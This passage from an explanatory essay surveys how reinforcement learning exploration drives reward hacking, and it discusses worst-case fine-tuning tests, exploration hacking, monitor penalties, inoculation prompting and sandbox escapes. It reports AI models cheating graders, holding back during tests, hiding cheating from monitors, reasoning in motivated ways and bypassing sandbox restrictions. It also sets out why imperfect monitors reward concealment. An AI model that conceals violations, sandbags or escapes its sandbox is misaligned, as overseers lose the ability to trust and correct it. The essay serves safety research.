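An exploit that earns reward is much like one of those 164 examples, because it shows the model that breaking the rule is rewarded. The comparison is imperfect, since the 164 examples were used in fine-tuning, not RL. When Baines and colleagues used RL on a smaller model, with no conflicting examples, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning. The documents kept more of their influence when the model could reason before choosing, but it still often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

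*Shallow Beliefs* tested the idea directly with reward hacking. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. They hoped this would keep the model from becoming worse in other ways after it learned to hack. But the model learned to hack sooner, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, and its scores for wider misbehaviour were then higher. They ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without training on the documents.

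The same method worked for creating a new association. The researchers trained a model on documents linking reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it made such judgements much more often. This increase did not occur without the documents. The researchers conclude that training on invented documents can add an association but does not easily override one already established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. They tested only one model in one environment, and a developer could use far more text than they did. But Tice and colleagues also found that their stories of good AI did not stop bad behaviour learned in narrow training from spreading.

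Text about cheating can also help a model cheat. The *Shallow Beliefs* documents described exploits as well as approving of them, and the descriptions probably helped the model find the exploits sooner. Tice and colleagues similarly say that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. They suggest adding good examples, putting existing discussions of bad AI in context and filtering out the most harmful details.

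A model may also understand that something is wrong and still do it. The OpenAI agent that copied a software library during training doubted whether this was allowed, but went ahead and earned a high reward. Training on more text about cheating might have strengthened the doubt, but the reward would still have favoured ignoring it.

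## Does training a model for danger, in order to test it, add to the risk?

Before releasing a model, some developers train a copy of it to be as dangerous as possible, to learn the worst that someone else could do with the model. Questioning the released version may not show them this. But the test produces a model that refuses almost nothing and may be more skilled than the original. For open-weight models, the risk is usually worth taking. This is less clear for the most capable closed models, because a dangerous copy of one could do much more damage.

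### What prompting can miss

A tester who only prompts a model can underestimate its ability. The model may refuse to answer, hold back on purpose, or have the knowledge but use the necessary tools badly. It may also succeed so rarely that the tester never sees a success, even though RL could make the skill common, as Qu's digit-string experiment showed.

Refusals are especially misleading for open-weight models, since anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers had been estimating the harm from such models by how often they refused unsafe prompts. That rate describes the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, retrained the company's own gpt-oss-120b as such an attacker would before its release.

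### The gpt-oss study

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good RL software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then used RL to improve it in two fields:

- **Biology.** The model practised with a web browser on a mixture of public and internal question sets. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to identify them.
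- **Cybersecurity.** The model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to retrieve. It had a command line, security software and a browser.

The researchers compared the results with o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology results show that refusals are a poor guide to what a model can do. On one test of long written answers about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology,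 it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

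OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI released gpt-oss but not the fine-tuned versions.

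Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated the worst that those models could do. That makes the comparison a cautious test of whether gpt-oss added to the danger. However, "worst case" is too strong a description of what they measured, because their training sets were fairly small and their tools were basic. They also did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which an attacker might do.

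They acknowledge that if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the ones already available, a series of small steps could take open-weight models past the High threshold without any single release looking like a large step. The cyber results also became outdated quickly, as AISI's December 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

### More recent tests

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a similar process for the company's open-weight model, Inkling. The company ran its own evaluations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The model card *Inkling-NVFP4* adds that the testing included versions with suppressed refusals.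 Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and released it. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison, and both have the same weakness.

Thinking Machines later tried releasing a model in stages. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company announced that customers could use and fine-tune the model through its own service, but that it would not publish the parameters until external safety testing was complete, which it expected to take about a week.

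Testers of closed models often switch off a safeguard without retraining the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a biology assessment for which OpenAI disabled the filters that normally block hazardous requests. These filters are separate from the model, so disabling them doesn't create a more dangerous set of parameters. It also reveals less than retraining would, because the model's own training to refuse remains in place.

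### Can a model resist the test?

Since RL can only reinforce what a model tries, a model could, in principle, hide an ability from its developer by never using it during the test. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in its title as deliberately altering exploration to influence the outcome of training.

The researchers built models that behave this way to find out whether the tactic could work. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B to perform badly on biosecurity questions or on coding tasks related to AI research. Some versions always held back, while others did so only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. On the coding tasks, one of the models that held back selectively passed about 65 percent of test cases normally and about 20 percent when the prompt contained the sign. The researchers then used ordinary RL to try to recover the hidden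 ability, as a tester would.

| Task | Version of the model | Result of the RL |
|---|---|---|
| GPU code | Told in its prompt to hold back | Full recovery within 100 steps |
| GPU code | Trained to hold back | Still well below full ability after 500 steps |
| Biology questions | Trained, with unpredictable wrong answers | Rose from 25% to over 50% |
| Biology questions | Trained, with predictable answers | No improvement |
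| General coding, sign of a test | Lightly trained | Two to three times its starting score |
| General coding, sign of a test | Heavily trained | Little improvement |
| Biology questions with a search tool, sign of a test | Trained | Became less accurate |

During the same training run, the last model got worse on the questions it classified as a test and better on the others. An unaltered copy improved on both, so the RL itself worked. Predictable answers made a model more resistant to training because they produce fewer of the differences in reward that GRPO needs. Holding back was also harder on tasks with many separate checks, because attempts that passed different numbers of checks earned different rewards. Testers can therefore make holding back harder by giving partial credit.

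Jang and colleagues could detect the deception fairly easily. A second language model that saw only the final answers could reliably distinguish models that were holding back from smaller ones that lacked the ability. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the parameters also exposed the deception. Noise normally makes a model worse, but on the coding tasks it temporarily improved the model that was holding back.

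Fine-tuning on correct examples, which does not depend on exploration, quickly restored the hidden abilities. It took 10 steps on the biology questions and 80 to 100 on the general coding tasks, where the examples came from a smaller model. But a tester may have no correct examples of a dangerous task that only the newest model can do. Jang and colleagues caution that their models were easy to catch because they reasoned openly about underperforming, and that narrow training of this kind is easy to disrupt.

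They then tested whether leading models would hold back without special training, and mostly they did not. When they told a model only that it was in RL training, exploration hacking was rare. When they also encouraged strategic reasoning and supplied a strategy, the accuracy of Gemini 3.0 Pro fell by up to 58 percentage points and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 45. Even then, most models that underperformed did so mainly for other reasons, such as to avoid disclosing harmful information.

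In a second, less reassuring version of the audit, twelve models had to discover the facts about their training by reading files. A judge model classed 17.9 percent of responses (43 of 240) as exploration hacking when the models had the least information, and 23.3 percent when they had the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack a natural inclination to do this, since many reasoned about the training but did not act on it. The results do not show that the behaviour is absent, but the 17.9 percent also does not estimate how often it happens in real training, because the researchers designed the scenario to bring out self-preservation. The audited models are also older than today's best, and o3's training showed that reasoning about oversight can increase during RL.

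### Measurement needs exploration

A tester who restricts exploration can get the same false reassurance from a model that is not hiding anything. Lowering the sampling temperature or penalising risky strategies can keep a rare skill from ever appearing in a run, just as it can with a rare exploit. The reward then stays flat, and the tester may conclude that the model lacks the skill. An attacker who later trains the model without those restrictions could discover that the model has it.

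So a developer who wants training to rule out unsafe strategies also needs a test that allows them. The test may well strengthen them, because it rewards the model for successful attacks. If some challenges are impossible, the test may also teach the model to look for answers outside the permitted limits, as in OpenAI's ordinary training.

Some restrictions don't spoil a measurement. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges, so the model had to solve them itself, and the researchers saw no cheating through the browser. An isolated network limits where an attack can reach without limiting which attacks the model tries. As long as the isolation holds, testers can therefore measure what the model can do without letting it affect the outside world.

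### Theft and escape

Training a copy of a model to be dangerous doesn't change the released model, unless the developer later trains the released model on the copy's output. The added risk is that someone could steal the copy or that it could escape the test environment.

How much thieves would gain by stealing a model trained for danger depends on what they could get without it. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, a skilled attacker could repeat the fine-tuning, so stealing OpenAI's fine-tuned version would have saved money and the work of assembling expert data. The stolen model would still have been weaker than o3 on most tests.

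A stolen copy of a leading closed model would be much more valuable, but anyone able to steal it could probably steal the ordinary model too, and removing refusals takes relatively little training. The copy therefore adds only the effects of the specialised training. It is hardly more dangerous than the original if that training achieved little, as it did for gpt-oss in cybersecurity. If the training achieved a lot, the developer has a very dangerous file to protect, but has also learned something important about the model before releasing it. Deleting the copy after testing would limit the risk of theft.

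Escape is mainly a concern in cybersecurity, where the copy has to practise breaking into computer systems. OpenAI could give the fine-tuned gpt-oss a command line and a browser at fairly low risk because it could not get through even a simulated network without hints. Current models can do so, and testing them in the same way would require much stronger isolation. The Hugging Face breach began in tests where OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true abilities. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and warns that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI does not describe the main model as fine-tuned for danger, so the incident is evidence only about testing with reduced safeguards. Losing control of a model trained both to hack and to comply with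 any request would presumably be even worse.

### The cost of not knowing

Skipping the test is also risky. If OpenAI had relied on the released gpt-oss's score of 0, it would have missed an ability that attackers could recover by removing the refusals. That ability was below OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI could not have known that from the score. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after learning that it is more dangerous than expected.

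Nobody can recall a stolen copy either, but a thief has to defeat the developer's security, while an open-weight release gives the model to everyone. The case for worst-case training is therefore strongest for open-weight models, provided the developer can secure the copy it trains for testing.

With a closed model, the developer can add a filter later or withdraw the model, so it has less need to create the most dangerous version in advance. It can start by testing the model with filters off, refusals removed and better tools. For gpt-oss, removing refusals and training the model to use a browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology. These measures could still miss a skill that appears only after extensive RL. This is most likely in cybersecurity, where a program can grade each attempt. Cybersecurity is also where an escaped copy could do the most harm by itself.

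## Can exploration be constrained without losing its benefits?

Testing a model's worst-case ability requires unconstrained exploration, but training the model for release does not. Developers can fix the tasks that reward cheating, penalise rollouts that cheat, tell the model that the exploit is allowed, or try to shape the motives behind its behaviour. Fixing the tasks should preserve the most benefits of exploration, because it removes only reward that the model should never have earned. But developers can't fix every task in a large run, so they usually fall back on penalties, which work well only if a monitor catches most of the cheating.

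### Maximising reward under a limit

Safe RL, an older field concerned mainly with robots and control systems, has a standard way to state the problem. In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of RL, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on its current state and its action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, for whatever the designer wants to limit. The aim is to find the policy π that solves:

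maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. Many algorithms turn the limit into a price, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The software updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. It then raises λ if the average cost is above the limit, lowers λ if the average cost is below it, and repeats both steps.

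Suppose a model earns an average reward of 0.6 by working honestly, because it solves 60 percent of its tasks, while an exploit always earns the full reward of 1. Without a limit on the exploit, the best policy uses it every time and earns 1 on average. If training limits the exploit to 5 percent of rollouts, the best policy uses it that often, works honestly in the rest and earns 0.62. The penalty for each use settles at 0.4, which reduces the exploit's reward to the same 0.6 that honest work earns on average.

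The average reward has fallen by 0.38, but the share of tasks the model actually solves has risen from zero to 57 percent. A drop in reward is therefore a poor measure of lost usefulness when some of the reward came from cheating. With robots, a drop in reward more often reflects a real loss of usefulness. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, unconstrained agents earned more reward than constrained ones by running through hazards, because a careful robot reaches fewer goals in the same time.

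The limit also applies only to the average cost. If one rollout in 10,000 ended in a disaster with a cost of 500 and the rest were harmless, the average would still satisfy a limit of 0.05.

*TAP* (2026), which trains language-model agents to carry out tasks safely, uses a reward with a fixed price on harm. Leaving out some small charges for using tools and checking facts, it is:

R = T − D × H − c₀ × I

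T is credit for the task, from 0 to 1, H is the amount of harm, and D is the penalty per unit of harm. I equals 1 if the agent achieved nothing and harmed nothing, so the last term stops the agent from becoming safe by refusing all work. On one of the three benchmarks, an agent that asks for permission, is refused and then stops still gets a credit of 0.6.

That credit can make caution worthwhile even when the risk is small. Suppose an action is forbidden with probability p, that taking it when it is forbidden causes harm of 1, and that the agent always gets permission when the action is allowed. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05 and D is 1, asking has the higher expected value whenever p is above about 3 percent.

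### Defining and detecting the cost

These methods work only if the training software can measure the harm they are meant to limit. A benchmark's designers know which actions are harmful because they wrote the rules. But in an ordinary coding task, a model might read a project's version history either to debug the code or to copy the answer. Blocking access to the history would prevent both uses, and prohibiting only copying would require a grader that can recognise it.

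Exploration is useful partly because it finds strategies that nobody anticipated, but it can find exploits in the same way, so a developer's list of forbidden actions could miss some of them. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through as its tasks become more complex and its models more capable. It cannot patch hacks it has not observed, so the share it has patched does not show how many remain.

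The constrained problem therefore has a second source of error besides the choice of d. If a monitor misses half of the harmful rollouts, the software will report a cost of 0.05 when the true cost is 0.10. The error grows if training favours the harm that the monitor misses.

### Repairing tasks

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model of RL to compare three remedies for cheating. In the model, two of them sometimes made concealed cheating the best choice, but removing the reward for all cheating never did. Repair removes that reward if it closes the loophole for every kind of cheating. It leaves the reward for honest work unchanged, so in principle the AI loses no useful ability.

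Some repairs are simple. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. When one added sentence stated which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. In matching episodes without that sentence, five of the models cheated 88 percent of the time. The paper tested finished models rather than models in training, but adding the same sentence to a training task would let a grader reward the honest response.

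A developer can also give the grader evidence that the agent cannot alter. *Truthgate* (2026) checks coding agents against a record they cannot edit, and *Signed RL Environments* (2026) applies this kind of protection to the reward during training. This would help with an agent that tampers with its test results, but not with one that finds the answer on a public website, unless the record also covers where the answer came from.

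Removing impossible tasks is harder, because a developer may discard very difficult ones along with them. Suppose a developer discards every task that the model fails 64 times in a row. This would remove all the impossible tasks on which the model never cheats, but also about 53 percent of the tasks that the model can solve once in a hundred attempts. Using 512 attempts per task would reduce that loss to less than 1 percent, but would take eight times as much computation. Neither check would remove an impossible task that the model has already learned to exploit.

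Repairing an exploitable task may also come too late to undo the model's habit of trying to cheat. Once the exploit on an impossible task scores 0, every rollout in the group scores 0, so GRPO makes no update and training does nothing to discourage further attempts. Hochberg similarly finds that attempts to cheat decline only slowly after such a repair if they have little downside for the model. Tasks the model can solve honestly would correct the habit faster, because a failed exploit would then score lower than another rollout in its group.

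The main objection to repairing flawed tasks is that developers can only repair the flaws they find. If they use a monitor to find them, the remaining flaws will be those the monitor tends to miss, and training can keep reinforcing their exploitation. Repair also does little about a model that studies its graders without cheating, as o3 seems to have learned to do. Both problems are reasons to audit tasks in other ways too, while still closing known loopholes.

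### Penalising unsafe rollouts

When a developer cannot repair a task, it can still lower the reward of any rollout in which a monitor detects a violation. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates for agents that earn positive rewards for completing a mission and negative rewards when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule.

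A small example shows the problem. Suppose an exploit earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it. Honest work succeeds with probability h and earns 1 when it does. If the monitor catches a share q of the exploits, the average reward for using one is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

The exploit earns more expected reward than an honest attempt whenever 1 − 2q is greater than h. A model that can solve the task 80 percent of the time should therefore give up the exploit once the monitor catches more than 10 percent of attempts. On an impossible task, h is 0, so the exploit earns more whenever q is below one half, which is a realistic detection rate. Language-model monitors have caught well over 80 percent of the cheating on short coding problems, but only about 40 to 65 percent on tasks in real code repositories.

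The obvious response is to increase the penalty for detected exploits. If a detected exploit earns −9, exploiting an impossible task no longer raises expected reward once the monitor catches more than a tenth of attempts. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) points out that the law cannot fine people more than they own, whereas an AI developer writes the training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes. Rare audits could then deter every kind of agent, if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn when an audit will happen.

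But monitors also flag honest work. Suppose the monitor catches 10 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest attempts. To deter exploits, the penalty has to be more than 11 times the reward, because honest attempts risk it too. If the monitor wrongly flags 9 percent, the penalty has to be more than 90 times the reward, and if it flags exploits and honest attempts equally often, no penalty is large enough. Heavy penalties would also discourage useful exploration if the monitor flagged unusual honest solutions more often than ordinary ones.

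The detection rate may also fall during training. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating but only 30 percent of a concealed version, and that concealment lowers the model's reward by 0.1. With a penalty of −1, open cheating earns −0.8 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.3. Concealed cheating then earns the most on any task that the model can solve honestly less than 30 percent of the time. If the model switched from open to concealed cheating on those tasks, the monitor would flag 30 percent of rollouts instead of 90 percent, although the model would still be cheating in all of them.

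Hochberg's central result is that a penalty restores honest work on tasks the model is confident it can solve, but can favour concealment on the rest. In his example, concealment becomes the best choice once the model assigns more than an 8 percent chance to a task being unsolvable. Concealed cheating is rare at first, so the penalty can appear to work for some time before it fails.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying and stealing is, in training, the same as a penalty for getting caught, and predicts that the model will learn to avoid getting caught. Baum argues that reward can lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of evidence of what the developer wants. Better monitors help, but more training can make the model better at evading them.

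Experiments support a less gloomy conclusion. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied training against deception detectors that read a model's internal activity. The models learned to write code that had to pass a visible test, while the researchers held back other tests. The table, from Hochberg's reanalysis of the published results, shows how many runs produced a model whose pass rate was more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on all the tests.

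| Penalty setting | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Stronger penalties went with less apparent cheating, even though the detectors were imperfect and the models could learn to evade them. But the detectors' scores were a bad way to tell which models had improved. The detector gave the trained model a low deception score in 119 of the runs with a penalty, yet 75 of those models still had a gap of more than 10 points. Hochberg then looked at scores based on the original model's internal activity as it read the same outputs, because training could not have changed that activity. This second check flagged 52 of the 119 models, but 33 of the 67 that passed both checks still had a gap of more than 10 points.

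So it is reasonable for a developer to use penalties, but not to judge their success by the monitor used to impose them. Hochberg recommends comparing that monitor with a second, independent one that isn't used in training or in choosing which model to release. If the first monitor's alarms fell and the second's didn't fall similarly, that would suggest the model is concealing the penalized behavior. The comparison fails if the model has learned to evade both monitors.

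### Credit for stopping

Gans and Holden conclude that when an agent can erase the evidence of cheating, a developer has to make cheating less rewarding or harder to conceal. One way is to give the agent credit for stopping, as OpenAI's expanded graders now do when a task is broken. In the example above, a concealed exploit earned 0.3 on an impossible task, so honestly reporting that the task was impossible would have to earn more than 0.3.

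Rewarding a model for reporting that a task is impossible can encourage false reports. Suppose a solution earns a reward of 1 and a report earns 0.4, and the developer checks one report in five and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. A model that falsely reports a solvable task as impossible still earns 0.32 on average. That is more than it would earn by honestly attempting any task it solves less than 32 percent of the time, including the hard tasks it could learn most from. Checking every report would remove the incentive, but the developer would have to know which tasks have solutions.

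The timing of credit for reports also matters. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network trained on many tasks, introducing the credit at the same time as the penalty often failed. Reports failed to replace concealed cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs with one common training method and in all of the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start solved the problem in nearly all runs. When the credit came later, solvable tasks had probably already taught the network not to report, and it carried that habit over to tasks where reporting was right. These networks were far simpler than language models, but a developer could easily test whether rewarding reports from the start helps there too.

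### Penalising bad reasoning

A model often reveals in its written chain of thought that it plans to cheat, so developers might try to prevent cheating by penalising such reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a reasoning model in 2025. They used a second model to watch for cheating and reduced the first model's reward whenever it was caught. According to Hochberg, the model still cheated after prolonged training but no longer revealed its intention. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning, even if its performance is worse as a result.

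Later work found that reasoning can become misleading as RL proceeds. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gave models a written constitution and used a judge model to score their reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, meaning it served to justify a conclusion). As training progressed, the models used more motivated reasoning to defend behaviour that contradicted the constitution. Such justifications can also persuade a monitor that reads them.

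Baum argues that reward can favour reasoning that justifies an exploit, even if nobody grades the reasoning. GRPO credits every token in a rewarded rollout, so it reinforces an argument that the exploit is allowed as much as the exploit that follows. If the model instead concludes that the exploit is forbidden and stops, the rollout gets no reward.

Released models already produce arguments of this kind. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents that broke the rules rarely rejected them outright. They called the tests "the source of truth", for example, or treated a prohibition as applying only in normal cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic names motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as the two alignment problems behind its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems.

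Penalising a model's reasoning has a downside even if leaving it ungraded does not keep it honest. A bad argument in the written reasoning can still alert a careful reader, and a model that has learned not to write its plans down leaves less to read.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use a monitor without punishing the model. Its method, GRAFT, applies removable modules to reward hacking instead of dangerous knowledge. When the monitor detects a hack in a rollout, the model still learns from that rollout, but the update changes only parameters that the developer later removes. This can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed, presumably because they come to depend on the same parameters.

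A detected hack loses no reward under this method, so the model gains nothing by concealing it. The main limitation is that Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors. A large model might learn a concealed exploit very different from the detected ones, and the removable parameters might not contain it.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt but not the reward. If a model edits a test file after an ordinary request to fix a bug, it has reason to think the user would not want the edit. Rewarding the edit may make the model more willing to break rules in general. If the training prompt allows editing tests, the same edit counts as following instructions, and rewarding it should have less effect on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

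*Shallow Beliefs* used two such prompts. Both said that some training environments might have loopholes and gave examples. The stronger one asked the model to exploit them at every opportunity, because this would help the developers understand their environments, and described reward hacking as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case." Prompts like these kept reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour.

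*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* cites Anthropic's research on models that learned to hack in the company's own coding environments. Inoculation prompts changed how far the misbehaviour spread, even though the models behaved the same way during training. Models trained with a penalty for hacking also did not become more misaligned, so inoculation is not the only way to stop the spread. Inoculation is most useful for exploits that a monitor would miss, because the prompt applies to every rollout.

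The main objection is that the model still practises the exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, nearly every training rollout used an exploit, which left almost no honest solutions for the reward to reinforce. The models' low cheating rate without the prompt therefore does not mean they had become better at arithmetic. Listing exploits in the prompt can also help a model find them sooner. This may be acceptable for a loophole in a test file, but it would be reckless for a route out of the sandbox, because the practice itself is dangerous and the model would keep the ability.

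The model may also cheat again when an ordinary prompt resembles the one used in training. For example, a user who mentions that some tests are badly written might trigger the cheating by accident. This is part of a wider problem in which misbehaviour remains after training but appears only in response to certain triggers.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims for a less sharp separation between training and ordinary use. Labels in the prompt indicate how the model's work will be evaluated. The model learns how good behaviour differs between weaker and stronger forms of evaluation, and the researchers hope it will extend the pattern to oversight stricter than any used in training. Their two experiments were deliberately small. Awkwardly, the method teaches the model to attend to how it will be graded, which a reward-seeking model already does.

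### Shaping motives

Inoculation is one way to influence a model's motives rather than its actions. Riché and colleagues, who proposed exploring motives separately from actions, list several others. A developer could discard successful rollouts whose reasoning shows bad intentions, or adjust the model's internal activity to keep its character from drifting. The developer could also let the model report tasks that reward bad behaviour, or train it beforehand on text in which an AI competes hard without being dishonest.

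They argue for such methods partly because developers will not find every bad environment. They also expect some companies to train models deliberately for ruthless competition because it is profitable. A method that kept a model's values intact under such training would be valuable even though the strategies would remain available to the model.

The evidence is indirect. When training data present bad behaviour as educational, the behaviour mostly does not spread to other situations. Training a model only on rollouts with correct outcomes can still make it hack more if much of the reasoning in those rollouts is about exploits. Both results suggest that the context of an action affects what the model learns from it. Riché and colleagues accept that no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of motives from the effect of actions.

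In the work on motivated reasoning, RL strengthened models' false stories of good intentions without anyone asking for them, which makes the worry about such stories more concrete. A method that works by changing what a model writes about its reasons could therefore improve the stated reasons without changing the behaviour. The only good check is to test what the model does in unfamiliar situations.

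Discarding rollouts with bad reasoning also rewards a model for not showing its intentions, much as a penalty would, because only rollouts that look harmless contribute to training. Changing the prompt or adding training documents beforehand creates less pressure to hide intentions.

### OpenAI's announced changes

In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to training that combine several of these approaches. In pretraining, it plans to:

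- add more material on safety reasoning for agents, including the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access;
- cover the values and limits that it wants its models to respect in a wider range of situations;
- filter synthetic data more carefully for anything that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI's main change to RL is to use alignment reward models, which score behaviour for safety, throughout the training of its most capable models. These are meant to discourage unsafe behaviour in every task and at every stage. OpenAI also plans to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures, to exploit graders and tools less, and to avoid actions that harm outsiders. In direct response to the message boards, agents will practise resisting messages from unverified sources.

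OpenAI will also set thresholds for intervening during a run. Depending on how severe the problem is, it will contain the model immediately, or correct the problem during the run or before the next one. These thresholds may matter more than the new reward models, because OpenAI measured the worrying trends in its training only after the July incident.

The reward models are a form of penalty, so they carry the risk Hochberg describes. OpenAI appears to recognise this. According to Hochberg, it keeps rollouts flagged by its misalignment monitors in training, with their rewards unchanged, because penalising them could teach models to conceal what they do. The two policies are compatible if the monitors stay separate from the reward models and use different evidence. If both use similar models to evaluate the same rollouts, a model that learns to satisfy the reward models may also satisfy the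 monitors.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without these changes. Hochberg reports that on 20 September an agent in training bypassed its sandbox's network restrictions to contact an outside service, and that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. One incident so soon after the announcement is weak evidence of whether the changes work.

### What the constraints cost

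Few studies measure how constraints affect useful ability, and the best figures come from small experiments. *Steering RL Training* uses Qwen3-4B, a small model that learned within about 100 steps to overwrite the function that checked its code, and did so 79 percent of the time when tested. The benchmark compares penalties with screening, which removes flagged rollouts from training. It sets a sensible standard by counting a method as successful only if the model hacks no more than a baseline model and solves at least as many problems.

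Penalties can meet the second condition, at least for a while. According to Hochberg, the model that OpenAI penalised for detected cheating was more capable early in training than one trained without the penalty. This makes sense because a model that cannot get away with cheating has to practise the real task. Later, however, the penalty made the model's cheating harder to see. A developer that gives up such penalties to keep the reasoning readable may therefore end up with a less capable model, a trade-off that Baker and colleagues called a "monitorability tax".

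*Truthgate* roughly measures how warnings, which constrain a model without training it, affect cheating and performance on solvable tasks. Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, cheated on 24 of 60 impossible tasks under an ordinary prompt, and on 6 when the prompt added that the session was recorded. It passed 28 or 29 of 30 solvable tasks under each of three warnings and 29 without one, though a sample this small can rule out only a large loss. The researchers also tested whether the warning merely moved the cheating to places where the model believed nobody was looking. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks in that test, so the cheating had not simply moved, though the test could have missed a smaller shift.

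Developers can also constrain exploration by keeping a model close to its starting point, but it is unclear how much of the benefit this loses. In Hochberg's reanalysis, all 33 models that passed both checks but had a large gap came from runs with weak limits on drift. With two of the three detectors, every run with the strongest limit had a gap below 10 points. However, a small gap can also mean that a model's code failed the visible test as often as the hidden ones. Riché and colleagues expect this kind of limit to reduce ability, because it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

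None of these studies gives a figure for the ability lost through inoculation prompting or most other ways of shaping motives. The nearest estimate comes from pretraining, where adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered small models' average scores by two to four percentage points. Hu and colleagues report that their models had still learned the intended task once the removable parameters were gone.

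Most of these measurements could also miss the loss that matters most for exploration. A constrained model may solve as many ordinary problems as before but stop trying unusual approaches. That would show up much more in pass@k at large k, or on the hardest tasks, than in an average score. More freedom would not always help, as with the model that never tried a lap in Boat Race, but choosing a sensible limit requires knowing which honest strategies it removes.

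After the July incident, OpenAI paused training and postponed its largest planned run, a delay it called significant. Checking more tasks before a run begins may take little time by comparison.

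## How well do later safeguards contain what training has taught?

Repairs and penalties will miss some exploits, and much of a model's dangerous skill comes from ordinary progress in coding and science. Developers therefore also rely on later safeguards, the protections they add once the model has an ability. The best of these work well on models that a company runs itself, but are much weaker once someone else has the model's parameters. Companies have also often left them off during their own research.

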